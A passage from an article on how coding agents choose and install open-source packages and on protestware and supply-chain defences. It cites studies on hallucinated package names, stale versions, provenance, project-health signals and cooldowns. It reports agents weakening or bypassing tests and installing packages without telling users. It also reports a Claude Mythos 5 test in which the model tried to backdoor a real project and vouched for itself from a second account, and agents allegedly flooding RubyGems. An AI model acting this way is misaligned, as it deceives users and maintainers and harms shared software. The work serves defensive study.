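A coding agent's tools can detect only some of these responses. If npm removes a release, a request for that exact version fails, and a request for a version range resolves to a different release. If a maintainer deprecates a package, npm prints a warning written by the maintainer. PyPI now marks each project as active, archived or quarantined in the data that installers use. The package manager normally receives no sign that GitHub has banned a maintainer, that people are arguing in a discussion thread or that someone has launched a fork.

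Advisories are the most useful response for a machine because they list the affected versions in a standard format, and other tools reuse these lists. Cloudsmith's *Risk detection* describes a service that checks packages against OpenSSF's reports, received through the OSV database. A project that uses this service can block a bad release even if no one on the project has heard of it.

An agent that reads only advisories gets no warning about a release until somebody has classified it. When npm receives a report of malware, its staff confirm the report and remove the package before they publish an advisory. With jqwik 1.10.0, someone had to decide whether a printed sentence could be malicious, and under OpenSSF's rule they could reasonably have decided that it wasn't.

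## How coding agents choose packages and versions

An advisory protects an agent only if somebody publishes it before the agent installs the bad release. Before an advisory is out, the package and version the agent requests mostly determine what reaches the machine.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program print its results as a table. If the agent decides to use a package instead of writing the code itself, it usually gets the package's name from the model's training, although it may also look at what the project already uses, search the web or read documentation. It can then write a version into package.json from memory or leave the version to npm by running `npm install rowprint`. If the build or the tests then fail, the agent may change its code, the version or the package.

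A coding agent may install a package without telling the developer. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla et al., 2026) describes how an agent building a login system may install a password package without mentioning it in its reply.

Agents quite often use no package at all. Sharma and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, each based on a very popular package but never naming it. Claude Opus 5.5 declared no dependencies in 34 of its 180 runs, including 21 of the 30 runs based on npm packages. No maintainer can sabotage code that the agent wrote itself, but that code may have bugs that the maintainers of a widely used package fixed years ago.

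### Invented package names

A model can easily get a package's name wrong in Python, because the name used in code often differs from the name on PyPI. The image library Pillow, for example, is installed as `pillow` but imported as `PIL`. A model can also combine parts of real names into one that sounds right but doesn't exist.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model answered about 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript, and Churilov checked the package names in the answers against PyPI and npm. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions referred to a package that didn't exist when the model wrote the answer. Commercial models have improved little, since those from 2024 averaged 5.2% in the study that Churilov repeated. Open models averaged 21.7%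 in that earlier study, but the one open model in the new test did about as well as the commercial ones.

An invented name is mostly harmless while nobody has registered it, because the installation fails. But an attacker can register the name and wait for a model to suggest it, which is known as slopsquatting. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models, though outsiders can't register all 104. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names the models invented, or 1.1%. At least one of these packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

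Churilov tested models without tools, and an agent that can look up package names should do better. But a lookup only shows whether a package exists, so it stops helping once an attacker has registered the name. The agent then has to notice that something else is wrong with the package. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, found that agents spot suspicious package names much better than suspicious sources. Checking names and sources would not have helped with the colors package, which had the right name and came from the right registry.

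### Versions from memory and from the registry

Sharma and colleagues call a version stale if the agent's choice excludes the package's newest release, either because it names an exact older version or because it gives a range that ends too early. They ran each task three times with Claude Code, using Opus 5.5, and three times with another agent, OpenCode, using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Among runs in which the agent used the expected package, Opus chose a stale version in 29% and DeepSeek in 39%. These rates differed widely between registries.

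| Where the package comes from | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven Central (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

The main reason is how the agent gets the version number. Commands such as `npm install` look up the newest release, and the agents generally used them where available. GitHub Actions, which supplies ready-made steps for automated builds, has no such command, so both agents relied on memory. They asked for version 4 of one common step when version 7.0.1 was available. With Maven, Opus checked the registry before writing the project file in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14.

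The agents chose some old versions deliberately. For a project that had to run on Java 7, both usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language that still supported Java 7.

A choice that counts as good in this table can still install sabotaged code. An agent that runs `npm install rowprint` just after the maintainer publishes the sabotaged version, 1.4.3, gets that version, and the study would count its choice as up to date. If the agent types 1.4.2 from memory instead, it gets the working version, but the study would count that choice as stale, and YUL, the tool Sharma and colleagues built to enforce the newest release, would reject it.

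Choosing versions from memory isn't a reliable safeguard, though. The agent can pick a version with old security holes, and an old version number doesn't always mean old code. On GitHub Actions, "v4" is a label that the maintainer can move to new code at any time. An agent that writes "v4" may be three major versions behind and still get protest code published the same day.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, published in May 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. When asked to give a version beside each package from memory alone, nine of the ten models did so more than half the time. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the answers involved at least one version with a publicly recorded vulnerability. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving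 them versions from an outside source helped considerably.

Those percentages are higher than a typical project should expect, because the researchers used only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability. They also filled in the newest release whenever a model didn't name a version. This probably explains why the vulnerable version most often attributed to the models was Django 6.0.1, which is newer than most of the models' training data.

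GPT-5.4 gave versions for 95% of packages when the researchers asked for a version beside each import, but for only 6% when they asked for a separate list of requirements. A package name without a version in that list allows any release to be installed, including one that the maintainer hasn't written yet.

When the models did name versions, they tended to choose the same ones. For requests, a popular package for fetching web pages, 75% of the versions they named were 2.31.0. The typical version came out between 9 and 31 months before the model's training data ended. Models working from memory are therefore unlikely to name a newly sabotaged release, but they may all recommend the same flawed older one.

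An agent's training data can also lead it to reject a correct version. When YUL's output mentioned releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, DeepSeek treated the message as a possible prompt injection in 11 runs. In one, it wrote that version 7 of a build step "doesn't exist". Its caution was reasonable because the suggestion appeared in a tool's output with no sign of its author, much as jqwik's line did. But checking the official source would have settled the question, and DeepSeek did so in some runs.

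### When the build fails

An agent that installed colors 1.4.1 would probably have noticed only that the program had stopped responding, and then had to work out why. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of repair on 203 real updates in which a new version of a package had broken the project that used it. Agents had to install the new version and change the project's code so that it passed tests they couldn't see. The best combination of agent and model, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, succeeded in 100 cases (49%). All ten combinations failed in 65 cases.

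The researchers examined all 1,262 failures and found that in 29% of them the agent had misjudged what was broken, and in 6% it had weakened or bypassed tests. Passing tests also doesn't guarantee that an update works. Luo and colleagues cite a case that Spotify reported in September 2026, in which an automated update passed the company's checks and then failed for its users.

They also recorded where agents looked for information. Adding up their counts for all 2,030 runs gives these shares:

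- Agents ran a build or tests in 83% of runs.
- They inspected the package's own code or interface on the machine in 72%.
- They looked at documentation, release notes or migration guides in 30%.

The last figure matters for jqwik 1.10.0, whose release notes strongly discouraged using it with coding agents. An agent with these habits would probably have run the tests and received the hidden line without reading that warning. The habit of reading the package's code is more encouraging, because the loop in colors was plainly visible in the main file.

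Agents in this test read the code to learn how to use the new version, and in all 203 cases the right fix was to keep that version and adapt the project to it. After sabotage, the agent should usually go back to the previous version and tell the user. An agent that assumed every failed update was a compatibility problem might spend an hour trying to adapt a project to a package that contains an infinite loop.

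### Known vulnerabilities in real pull requests

In January 2026, Singla and colleagues published a comparison of 117,062 dependency changes that agents and people had made in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. They counted a version as vulnerable only if its flaw was public before the author opened the pull request, so anyone who checked could have known about it.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
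| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Of these, known-vulnerable versions | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents made 826 changes that fixed a vulnerability and 924 that introduced one, for a net effect of −98. Humans made 1,975 changes that fixed a vulnerability and 659 that introduced one, for a net effect of +1,316. A change can count as a fix if it updates or removes a vulnerable package.

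Each change counts once, whether it involves one minor flaw or ten critical ones, but the paper's breakdown by severity appears to count flaws individually. Those figures add up to a net effect of −979 for agents and +1,245 for humans. Counting flaws instead of changes therefore makes little difference to the human result but makes the agents' result ten times worse.

The net effect also depends heavily on the work each group was doing, because vulnerabilities can only be fixed in projects that already have them. Suppose an agent and a human each choose a vulnerable version for two of every 100 packages they add. The agent gets 100 tasks that each require a new package. The human gets 50 of those tasks and 50 requests to repair a vulnerable package, and completes every repair safely. The agent's net effect is −2 and the human's is +49, even though they are equally careful.

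In the GitHub data that Singla and colleagues studied, human pull requests contained nearly ten dependency changes each on average, while agents' pull requests contained fewer than two. This suggests that the two groups were doing different kinds of work, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the tasks were comparable. The agents' pull requests did less to remove known vulnerabilities, but humans given the same tasks might not have done better.

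Comparing 2.46% with 1.64% is fairer because it covers only the versions that each group brought in, though different languages or older projects could still explain some of the gap. When they chose a vulnerable version, both groups usually had a safe one available, agents in 87% of cases and humans in 83%. But the agents' mistakes were harder to fix, because reaching a safe version required a new major version in 37% of their cases, compared with 13% for humans. We would expect this difference if agents sometimes relied on memory of a package's outdated release series.

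Twist and Zhang studied 26,760 agent-written pull requests from the same collection, covering five agents, and reached a more favourable conclusion. The agents gave a version for 75% of the dependencies they added. The figure was 100% for JavaScript and TypeScript and 47% for C#. But they counted ranges such as ^1.4.0 as versions, and a range can let in a sabotaged release.

Twist and Zhang's numbers are also hard to reconcile with those of Singla and colleagues. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 new dependencies, while Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 additions by agents. Twist and Zhang covered fewer languages, but that hardly explains the gap. They found that only nine of 7,480 JavaScript or TypeScript pull requests added a package, which looks too low. Singla and colleagues' count may be too high if it treats a moved line as a removal and an addition. The finding that only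 1.3% of agents' pull requests add a dependency therefore needs some caution.

### Whether agents favour the same packages

If agents keep choosing the same few packages, a protest by one maintainer will reach more projects. The evidence that they do so varies considerably with how much choice they had.

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight older models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an outside package. Each model used only 32 to 39 different packages in total. The reference solutions for 305 of the tasks didn't need NumPy, a package for numerical work, but models used it in 192 of those tasks.

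Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code in four new projects, using open-ended prompts such as a request to recommend a testing framework. Claude Code chose shadcn/ui in 90% of its identifiable picks for interface components, and pytest in every pick for testing Python code. Some of the study's other high figures, such as 91% for the payment company Stripe, concern commercial services, where a lone maintainer's protest is less of a worry.

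The study's claim that agents "build, not buy" is overstated, since custom code made up only 12% of identifiable picks. Its publisher, Amplifying, sells research to toolmakers who want agents to choose their products, so it has an interest in presenting agents' choices as decisive. The basic pattern is still believable, because Ong and Vikati report the counts and Claude Code gave fairly consistent answers when they reworded the questions.

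Twist and Zhang found much more variety, with agents importing 3,988 different outside packages. Many of those agents were working on existing projects, where earlier developers had already made most of the choices. A few packages still appeared often. Among pull requests that imported an outside package, React, a tool for building web pages, appeared in 36% of the JavaScript and TypeScript ones (1,013 of 2,847), and pytest appeared in 42% of the Python ones. People also use both heavily, and none of these studies compares agents with people on the same open-ended tasks.

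Agents' package choices are therefore probably most concentrated when they start a new project, and those choices can change suddenly. Lulla and colleagues note that one new model version in Ong and Vikati's study switched from the database tool Prisma to a rival, Drizzle. A change like that could make many new projects depend on a different group of maintainers without any developer deciding to switch.

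These studies count the packages an agent chooses directly, but protestware can also come from the packages those depend on. Netlify's tool, for example, received colors through a chain of four other packages. When many agents choose the same package, they also install the smaller packages it depends on, some of which may have a single maintainer. Nobody seems to have measured how much this adds to the reach of one person's protest.

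Agents may also weaken the connection between developers and maintainers. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that developers who rely on AI have less direct contact with the projects whose code they use, and that many maintainers depend on this contact to earn something from their work. If the paper is right, more maintainers may come to share Marak Squires's grievance about unpaid work, and fewer developers will see warnings on a project's page.

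### How these measures would score sabotage

Suppose an agent had added node-ipc 10.1.2 to a project on the morning of 8 March 2022, shortly after Brandon Nozaki Miller published it. The package was real, the version was the newest and no advisory mentioned it, so the agent would have done well on every measure described here. But the package could have overwritten files on a computer in Russia or Belarus. An agent that chose the previous month's version would have avoided that risk but scored worse for staleness.

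No one appears to have published a test of how coding agents handle sabotage by a maintainer. Singla and colleagues are planning a benchmark that tests whether agents avoid versions that have known vulnerabilities or appear on a list of banned releases. None of its tasks involves a trusted package that turns harmful before anyone has listed it. Lulla and colleagues plan to measure whether Claude Code and Codex tell users about the packages they add. That information would help users trace the damage but not prevent it. Ramon Batllet's session with jqwik remains the only encounter between a coding agent and real protestware that anyone has documented in detail.

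A useful test would run the agent in a sandbox and give it a genuine package from the correct registry, with a new release from its rightful maintainer that behaves badly. Researchers would record whether the agent noticed the problem before running the code, whether it went back to the earlier version, and what it told the user. The test would also need many harmless updates, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing to install anything new.

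## What an agent can learn about a package before installing it

Before an agent installs rowprint 1.4.3, it can look up who published the release, how many people download the package, how the project reviews its changes and what the maintainer has said in public. The table gives the result of each check for four releases, based on what was public when each came out. "Clean" means a careful agent would have found no reason to stop. npm didn't offer provenance in 2022, so the provenance row gives what a check would have found for the two older releases.

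| Signal | What it proves | colors.js (2022) | node-ipc (2022) | jqwik 1.10.0 | node-ipc takeover (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's account | Which account uploaded the release | Clean | Clean | Clean | Warning: the account had never published node-ipc |
| Provenance | Which source code and build produced it | Clean | Clean | Clean | Warning, but only if earlier releases had provenance |
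| Popularity | Many projects download it | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Age | Earlier versions have worked for years | Weak warning: first release in over two years | Clean | Clean | Weak warning: first release in 21 months |
| Project-health score | How the project works | Probably low | Unclear | Probably low | Probably low |
| Public statements | What the maintainer thinks or plans | Warning, from 2020 | None known | Warning, from 2025 | None known |
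| Past conduct | What the maintainer has done to users | Warning: faker, three days earlier | None known | None known | Misleading: the 2022 sabotage was someone else's |
| Release notes and licence | What the maintainer chose to disclose | None known | Clean for 10.1.1; new licence in 9.2.2 | Warning: notes advised against coding agents | Warning: no matching change in the public source |
| Need for the package | Whether the project can do without it | Often can | Sometimes can | Hard to replace | Sometimes can |

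### Publisher identity and provenance

Provenance is signed evidence of the source code and build process that produced a package. On npm, it usually goes with trusted publishing, in which a maintainer registers an automated build workflow that publishes releases under its own short-lived identity. Nobody then has to keep an access token that could be stolen. Previously, a package could have only one such workflow, so some maintainers kept a long-lived token for test versions or older release lines. GitHub removed that limit in September 2026 (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*).

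npm's *Generating provenance statements* describes provenance as a verifiable link to a package's source code and build instructions, and warns that it doesn't guarantee the package is free of malicious code.

On 11 May 2026, attackers got their code into the automated release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages. Every release carried valid provenance naming the correct repository, workflow and branch. SLSA (2026), a project that defines levels of build security, argues that a build platform with stronger isolation would have prevented the attack, but concedes that isolation can't show whether source code was written with good intentions. It also notes that the workflow runs that published the malware had ended in failure, which an agent could check.

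Three weeks later, a compromised maintainer account published malware in more than 30 Red Hat packages from short-lived branches, which are separate lines of work within a repository. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, these packages had valid provenance too. A check that compared each release's branch with those of earlier releases would probably have flagged them, but Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that such a check raises an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases. Ignoring the branch or version label reduces that to 13.9%.

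Until GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, trusted publishing identified a repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, which left more than 1,500 npm packages open to attack (Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*).

An agent can also check whether the publishing account is new to the package. This check would have flagged the node-ipc takeover, but it would have missed all 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher Santos-Grueiro could identify or infer, because each came from an account that had published the package before.

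Adventures in Nodeland's *Why "Trusted Publishing" Can't Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) makes a related argument about axios, a popular package for fetching data over the web. In March an attacker tricked its lead maintainer into installing malware, then published two bad versions from the maintainer's account. The newsletter argues that provenance would have confirmed the right person without showing whether that person was in control. axios is a weaker example of this than TanStack, because some earlier axios releases had come through trusted publishing and the two bad ones hadn't, so a comparison would have exposed them.

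Protestware can come from a package's legitimate maintainer. Marak Squires had full control of colors when he published version 1.4.1, so an agent that confirmed he was the publisher would still have needed to know what he meant the release to do.

### What a pass is worth

The size of this gap is easy to calculate. The rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1 release in 100,000 is bad, with half of the bad ones coming from account takeovers and half from rightful maintainers. A provenance check passes 99% of honest releases, 99% of sabotaged ones and 5% of takeovers. Out of 10 million releases, the check would sort them like this:

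| | All releases | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,999,900 | 9,899,901 | 99,999 |
| Takeover | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Sabotage | 50 | 49.5 | 0.5 |

Before the check, a release had a 1 in 200,000 chance of being a takeover and the same chance of being sabotage. If it passes, the chance of a takeover falls by 95%, to about 1 in 4 million, but the chance of sabotage doesn't change. The total risk roughly halves, and about 95% of what remains is sabotage.

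Bayes' rule gives the reason. To update the odds that a release is bad, multiply them by the rate at which bad releases pass, divided by the rate at which honest ones pass:

- For a takeover, the multiplier is 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05.
- For sabotage, it is 0.99 / 0.99, which is 1.

Checking a package's signature doesn't change the odds that a release is sabotaged, because the same person publishes the honest releases and the sabotaged one in the same way. A stricter check or stronger signatures wouldn't help.

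A failed check raises the chance of a takeover 95-fold, but only to about 1 in 2,100, so more than 99.9% of the releases that fail do not come from a takeover. If an agent reported every failure as an attack, its user would soon ignore the warnings.

The assumption that only 5% of takeovers pass the check is generous. Santos-Grueiro tested a real check of this kind, an optional setting in the package manager pnpm that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. It flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases from 12 reconstructed attacks, so 59% passed. With 59% in place of 5% in the example, a pass removes about 41% of the takeover risk instead of 95%. In a wider count of npm malware advisories, the setting would have flagged at most 12% of the malicious versions, mainly because most of the attacked packages had never had provenance, so its absence was not a warning sign. Santos-Grueiro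 also judges that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the setting with access they already had.

An agent could instead refuse every package without provenance. Among npm packages that release regularly, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51% of popular ones and 26% of randomly chosen ones, so that rule would exclude about half of the popular packages.

Even the milder setting can block legitimate releases. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages, and 14 of those failures came from a single release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. pnpm flagged the release as a possible takeover, so an agent that trusted the warning would have rejected the fix.

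Small risks add up when agents install many packages. Bloom Security, which sells protection against such risks, told Adebayo that agents install close to 350 packages a month on some developers' machines, not counting transitive dependencies. At the invented rate, a company with 1,000 such machines would install nearly two sabotaged releases a month on average, with or without provenance checks. These installs would come in bursts, because many of the machines would install the same packages.

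### Popularity, age and project health

A high download count shows that many projects use a package, but the count can be doubtful. *Active Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) reports more than 10 million weekly downloads for node-ipc in May 2026, while SafeDep gives 822,000. Checking popularity helps an agent avoid invented package names and unknown packages. Other users of a popular package may also find a fault in a release before the agent installs it, but popularity doesn't protect whoever installs that release first.

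Popular packages also attract attacks and protests. According to Adventures in Nodeland, whose author was a target too, the campaign that caught the axios maintainer approached people behind several other heavily used packages, including Lodash and Express. A maintainer who wants large companies to notice a protest needs a package that those companies use.

A package's age shows that earlier versions worked, but it is weak evidence about the new one. A long gap between releases is more informative. For example, colors 1.4.1 was the first ordinary release in over two years, and the node-ipc takeover ended a gap that Likhith puts at 21 months. But many finished packages go years without a release until somebody finds a security flaw, so a gap is a reason to read the change, not to refuse it.

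Project-health tools combine several such signs. OpenSSF's Scorecard, for example, scores projects out of ten on practices such as reviewing changes before accepting them. It would probably have taken points off both colors, which had been dormant, and jqwik, which Johannes Link ran alone. But it would probably also take points off thousands of other small projects whose maintainers have never harmed anyone.

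One ingredient of these scores, evidence that a second person approved a release, deserves more attention than the total. It can, in principle, separate honest work from sabotage, because a protester may struggle to find a colleague willing to approve the sabotage. SLSA's newest version includes a way to record whether a change met a project's review rules. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a second person had reviewed 30% of honest releases and 5% of sabotaged ones. Accepting only reviewed releases would cut the sabotage risk to a sixth, but it would also reject 70% of honest releases.

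Adventures in Nodeland proposes that npm require a second maintainer's approval for the most downloaded 0.1% of packages. This would be a real obstacle to sabotage if the registry enforced it, but if enforcement were left to the project, Squires could have removed the second maintainer, as he removed at least one developer from colors. The newsletter concedes that the rule may look impossible for packages with only one maintainer.

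### What maintainers have said and done

Squires and Link had both made their complaints public months before they acted. Besides Squires's warning on GitHub, Fan and colleagues point to his blog post from April 2021, "Monetizing Open-source is problematic". An agent could have found both men's complaints in seconds.

A maintainer's public complaints are weak evidence of coming sabotage, because complaining is common and sabotage is rare. Suppose 1 release in 200,000 is sabotaged, and 40% of saboteurs complain publicly beforehand, as do 2% of honest maintainers. A complaint then makes sabotage about 20 times as likely, but only 1 in 10,000 releases from maintainers who complained would be sabotaged. If 20% of honest maintainers complain, which seems possible given how many of them work unpaid, the figure is 1 in 100,000. Nobody appears to have measured how often either group complains, and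 two well-known cases are too few to estimate it.

An agent that avoided every aggrieved maintainer would punish many people for speaking out. Maintainers would learn to keep quiet, and the next saboteur would give no warning. The policy would most hurt people with the most to complain about, such as volunteers who need users to attract funding or developers whose country is at war. The agent would also be treating protest and vandalism alike, although Kula and Treude distinguish between them.

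How an agent should treat a maintainer's statement depends on its subject. In his essay on generative AI, Link gave his opinion of an industry but didn't mention what he might do to jqwik, so an agent should ignore the essay. Squires's warning that companies should pay him or fork the code was practical information about who would maintain the package. A company that forked the code after his 2020 warning would have been safe in January 2022, and he could hardly have objected. An agent can report such a warning and suggest paying the maintainer without treating the person as a suspect.

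Past conduct is better evidence and fairer to use. Squires emptied faker three days before he sabotaged colors. An agent that noticed both packages had the same publisher would have had good reason to refuse anything new from him that week. This is the strongest warning in the table for any of the three protests. After March 2022 the same reasoning applied to Brandon Nozaki Miller's other packages.

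But a bad record belongs to a person, not a package name. A project that dropped node-ipc because of Miller would have escaped the 2026 takeover only by luck, because the malicious releases came from another maintainer's account. There is also no obvious rule for when a record should stop counting, even for someone like Link, who replaced his destructive instruction within four days. Sabotage can harm maintainers who had no part in it, too. After the node-ipc affair, one user quoted by Cheong and colleagues wrote that the trust open source had built on goodwill was "now practically gone".

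### Release notes and licences

Release notes show what a maintainer chose to disclose. They are the only source that would have kept an agent away from jqwik 1.10.0, and Ars Technica reported that the notes for 1.10.1 repeat the warning about coding agents. An agent that reads such a warning should stop and tell its user, who may prefer a library whose author doesn't object to coding agents.

The absence of a warning proves much less, as node-ipc 10.1.1 showed. The new licence in 9.2.2 was a better clue, because licence changes are unusual in a release numbered as a bug fix and easy for a program to detect. Most licence changes have ordinary explanations, so a change is another reason to look more closely at the package.

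The takeover left a different gap because the malware, Wiz found, was never in node-ipc's public repository. An agent that looked there for matching source or notes would have found none, which would have been a fair reason to wait.

As with test output, an agent should treat release notes as claims about the software and never as instructions to itself.

### Doing without the package

The surest way to avoid a maintainer's sabotage is not to install the package. Many programs that use the colors package need only a few control codes, and Node.js now has a built-in function for styling terminal text. JavaScript also has a built-in replacement for left-pad. These built-in features need almost no upkeep and don't make a project depend on another maintainer.

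Writing a replacement is harder to justify. The illustrative rates suggest that the risk of protest alone is seldom reason enough. A package with four releases a year would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a sabotaged release in any year. If cleaning up took 20 hours, the expected loss would be under two seconds of work a year. If the package brought in 49 others with the same release rate and risk, the expected loss would be a little over a minute a year, which is less time than it takes to review even a short function.

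The calculation changes when the damage could be far worse than 20 hours of work, as with stolen passwords or a wiped disk. It also changes when the function is so simple that nobody will ever need to revise it, such as one that pads a string. Time zone code does need revising, because governments keep changing the rules, and homemade encryption is a bad idea for anyone. jqwik does far too much for a short function to replace it.

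Coding agents have made it easy to write a function, but someone still has to maintain it. When 1,000 projects share a package with a bug, one maintainer can fix it for all of them, but if an agent has written a similar function for each project, each must find and fix its own bugs. Copying the code out of a package has the same drawback, and the copy may include the protest, as happened with sweetalert2.

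### When publishers and contributors are agents

Relying on any of these signals means assuming that a person runs the account. On 11 and 12 May 2026, AI agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, which stopped accepting new users for four days. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, attribute the uploads to agents inside OpenAI. They infer this partly from hundreds of package names containing "oai", which anybody could have typed. Packages like these have no history and no users, so checking age and popularity still works well against them.

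Endorsements are less reliable evidence. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. The agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, bundling it with a working bug fix. When a bystander read the code and warned that it was malicious, the agent used a second account to vouch for it (The Hacker News, *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*, 2026). The maintainer rejected the change. Friendly comments and long lists of contributors are now easy to produce, so they should count for little unless an agent choosing a package can tell who the commenters and contributors are.

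### Questions to answer before adding a package

An agent can put these checks in order, starting with the ones that may make the rest unnecessary.

1. Can the language's built-in functions, or a package the project already has, do the job? If so, use them. If a short function that will never need revising would do, write it and tell the user.
2. Is this the right package? Confirm the exact name through the project's official documentation, not only on the registry.
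3. Did the usual account and build process publish this version? If earlier releases had provenance and this one doesn't, hold it until there is an explanation.
4. Has the person who controls the package sabotaged any package before? If so, ask the user. Opinions and complaints don't count.
5. Do the release notes or licence contain a new restriction or a request that agents stay away? Report it to the user and wait for an answer.
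6. What changed in the code since the last version known to work, including any new dependencies, and does each change fit the package's purpose? Only this question addresses sabotage by a maintainer with a clean record.
7. If the answers so far are wrong, what could the package damage, and how would the project go back? An agent that can't answer shouldn't install the package on a machine that holds anything valuable.

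## Waiting, pinning and isolating

A package manager can block a release that is only a day old, and a sandbox can keep a program from reading passwords. These rules apply to every package, regardless of who published it or what its author thinks about wars or AI companies, so they still work when an agent has misjudged a maintainer or the maintainer gave no warning.

### Exact pins and lockfiles

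A lockfile keeps an agent on versions the project has already used, as long as the agent installs from it and doesn't write a new one. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes a newsletter about package managers, recommends that agents regenerate a lockfile only when asked. If a task needs a new package, the agent should show a reviewer the proposed lockfile change before installing anything. Vaughan's *Safe Dependency Management with Codex CLI* puts a similar rule in AGENTS.md. Such a rule is easy to add, but a model may ignore it. An automatic check that rejects unrequested lockfile changes runs whether or not the model follows the rule.

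Package managers have also tightened the checks behind lockfiles. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that pnpm now rejects a lockfile entry that lacks a checksum and stops if a download doesn't match its checksum. Since July, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than fourteen days old. This helps projects that pin a version number without a checksum, because a maintainer could previously add a file to a release from years ago.

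A pin keeps a project on whatever version it was using when somebody set the pin. An agent that added the colors package on the evening of 8 January 2022 could have recorded version 1.4.1, and everyone who installed from that lockfile would have requested the version with the endless loop. Pins also keep old security flaws in place until somebody updates the pinned version.

### Cooldowns

A package manager with a cooldown checks when each version came out, skips those that are too new, and picks the newest remaining version in the allowed range. With a three-day cooldown and no lockfile, the colleague who sets up the project on Thursday gets rowprint 1.4.2, because 1.4.3 came out on Wednesday. From Saturday, the same command installs 1.4.3.

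William Woodruff, who co-wrote the PyPI proposal on deletions, argued for this in November 2025, and support has spread quickly since. The table shows support as of late 2026 and mostly follows *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026).

| Tool | Cooldown |
|---|---|
| pnpm 11 and later | One day by default |
| npm | Off by default; the user sets a number of days |
| Yarn, Bun, pip, uv, Poetry, Bundler | The user can set one |
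| Composer (PHP) | The user can set one, since version 2.11 in October |
| Cargo (Rust) | Opt-in from Rust 1.100 |
| NuGet (.NET) | A setting in the .NET 11 release candidate |
| Maven and Gradle (Java) | None that Nesbitt could find |
| Dependabot | Three days by default, except for security updates |
| Renovate | Three days for npm packages in its "best practices" settings |

The Cargo entry comes from Gooding's *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (2026), and the NuGet entry from Nesbitt's *This Week in Package Management* (2026). Java's absence matters for jqwik because a Java project's update bot can impose a wait, but the build tool that an agent runs cannot.

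pnpm's default is weaker than it looks. pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* explains that if every version in the requested range is too new, pnpm installs one anyway. pnpm also adds that version to a list of permanent exceptions and prints a single message about it. An agent that asks for exactly `rowprint@1.4.3` would therefore get it an hour after release. If the user sets the wait explicitly, even to the same one day, pnpm switches to a strict mode. It then asks for approval in an interactive terminal and fails with an error everywhere else, which is the safer result for an unattended agent.

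The rule also needs a publication date that the publisher can't choose. Shocm (2026), in *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy*, explains that Composer's cooldown was left out of the previous version for this reason. The existing date could come from a Git commit or the package's own files, so an attacker could have backdated a release. Dependabot still has this problem with GitHub Actions because it uses the commit date. A release published yesterday from a hundred-day-old commit passes a seven-day wait. When a registry gives no date, Renovate treats the release as too new, according to its *Minimum Release Age*, while pnpm skips the check by default.

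A setting can also fail without anyone noticing. Nesbitt mentions an old copy of pnpm that ignored the cooldown setting during an attack on the build tool Nx. npm 12 and pnpm 12 stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise. In November, Nesbitt reported that pnpm had fixed a bug that could skip the cooldown check.

A company can enforce a waiting period without relying on each machine's settings by making everyone download packages through its own server. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a server that holds npm and PyPI releases for seven days. It refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases. Using a server also prevents an agent from lifting the wait by editing a project file.

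### Which episodes a wait would have stopped

Cooldowns have a good record against account takeovers. Woodruff looked at ten supply chain attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives the example of chalk and debug, two npm packages that an attacker hijacked in September 2025. npm cleaned them up in about two hours. But GitHub also says that a cooldown does little against sabotage by a maintainer, and the episodes described so far support this.

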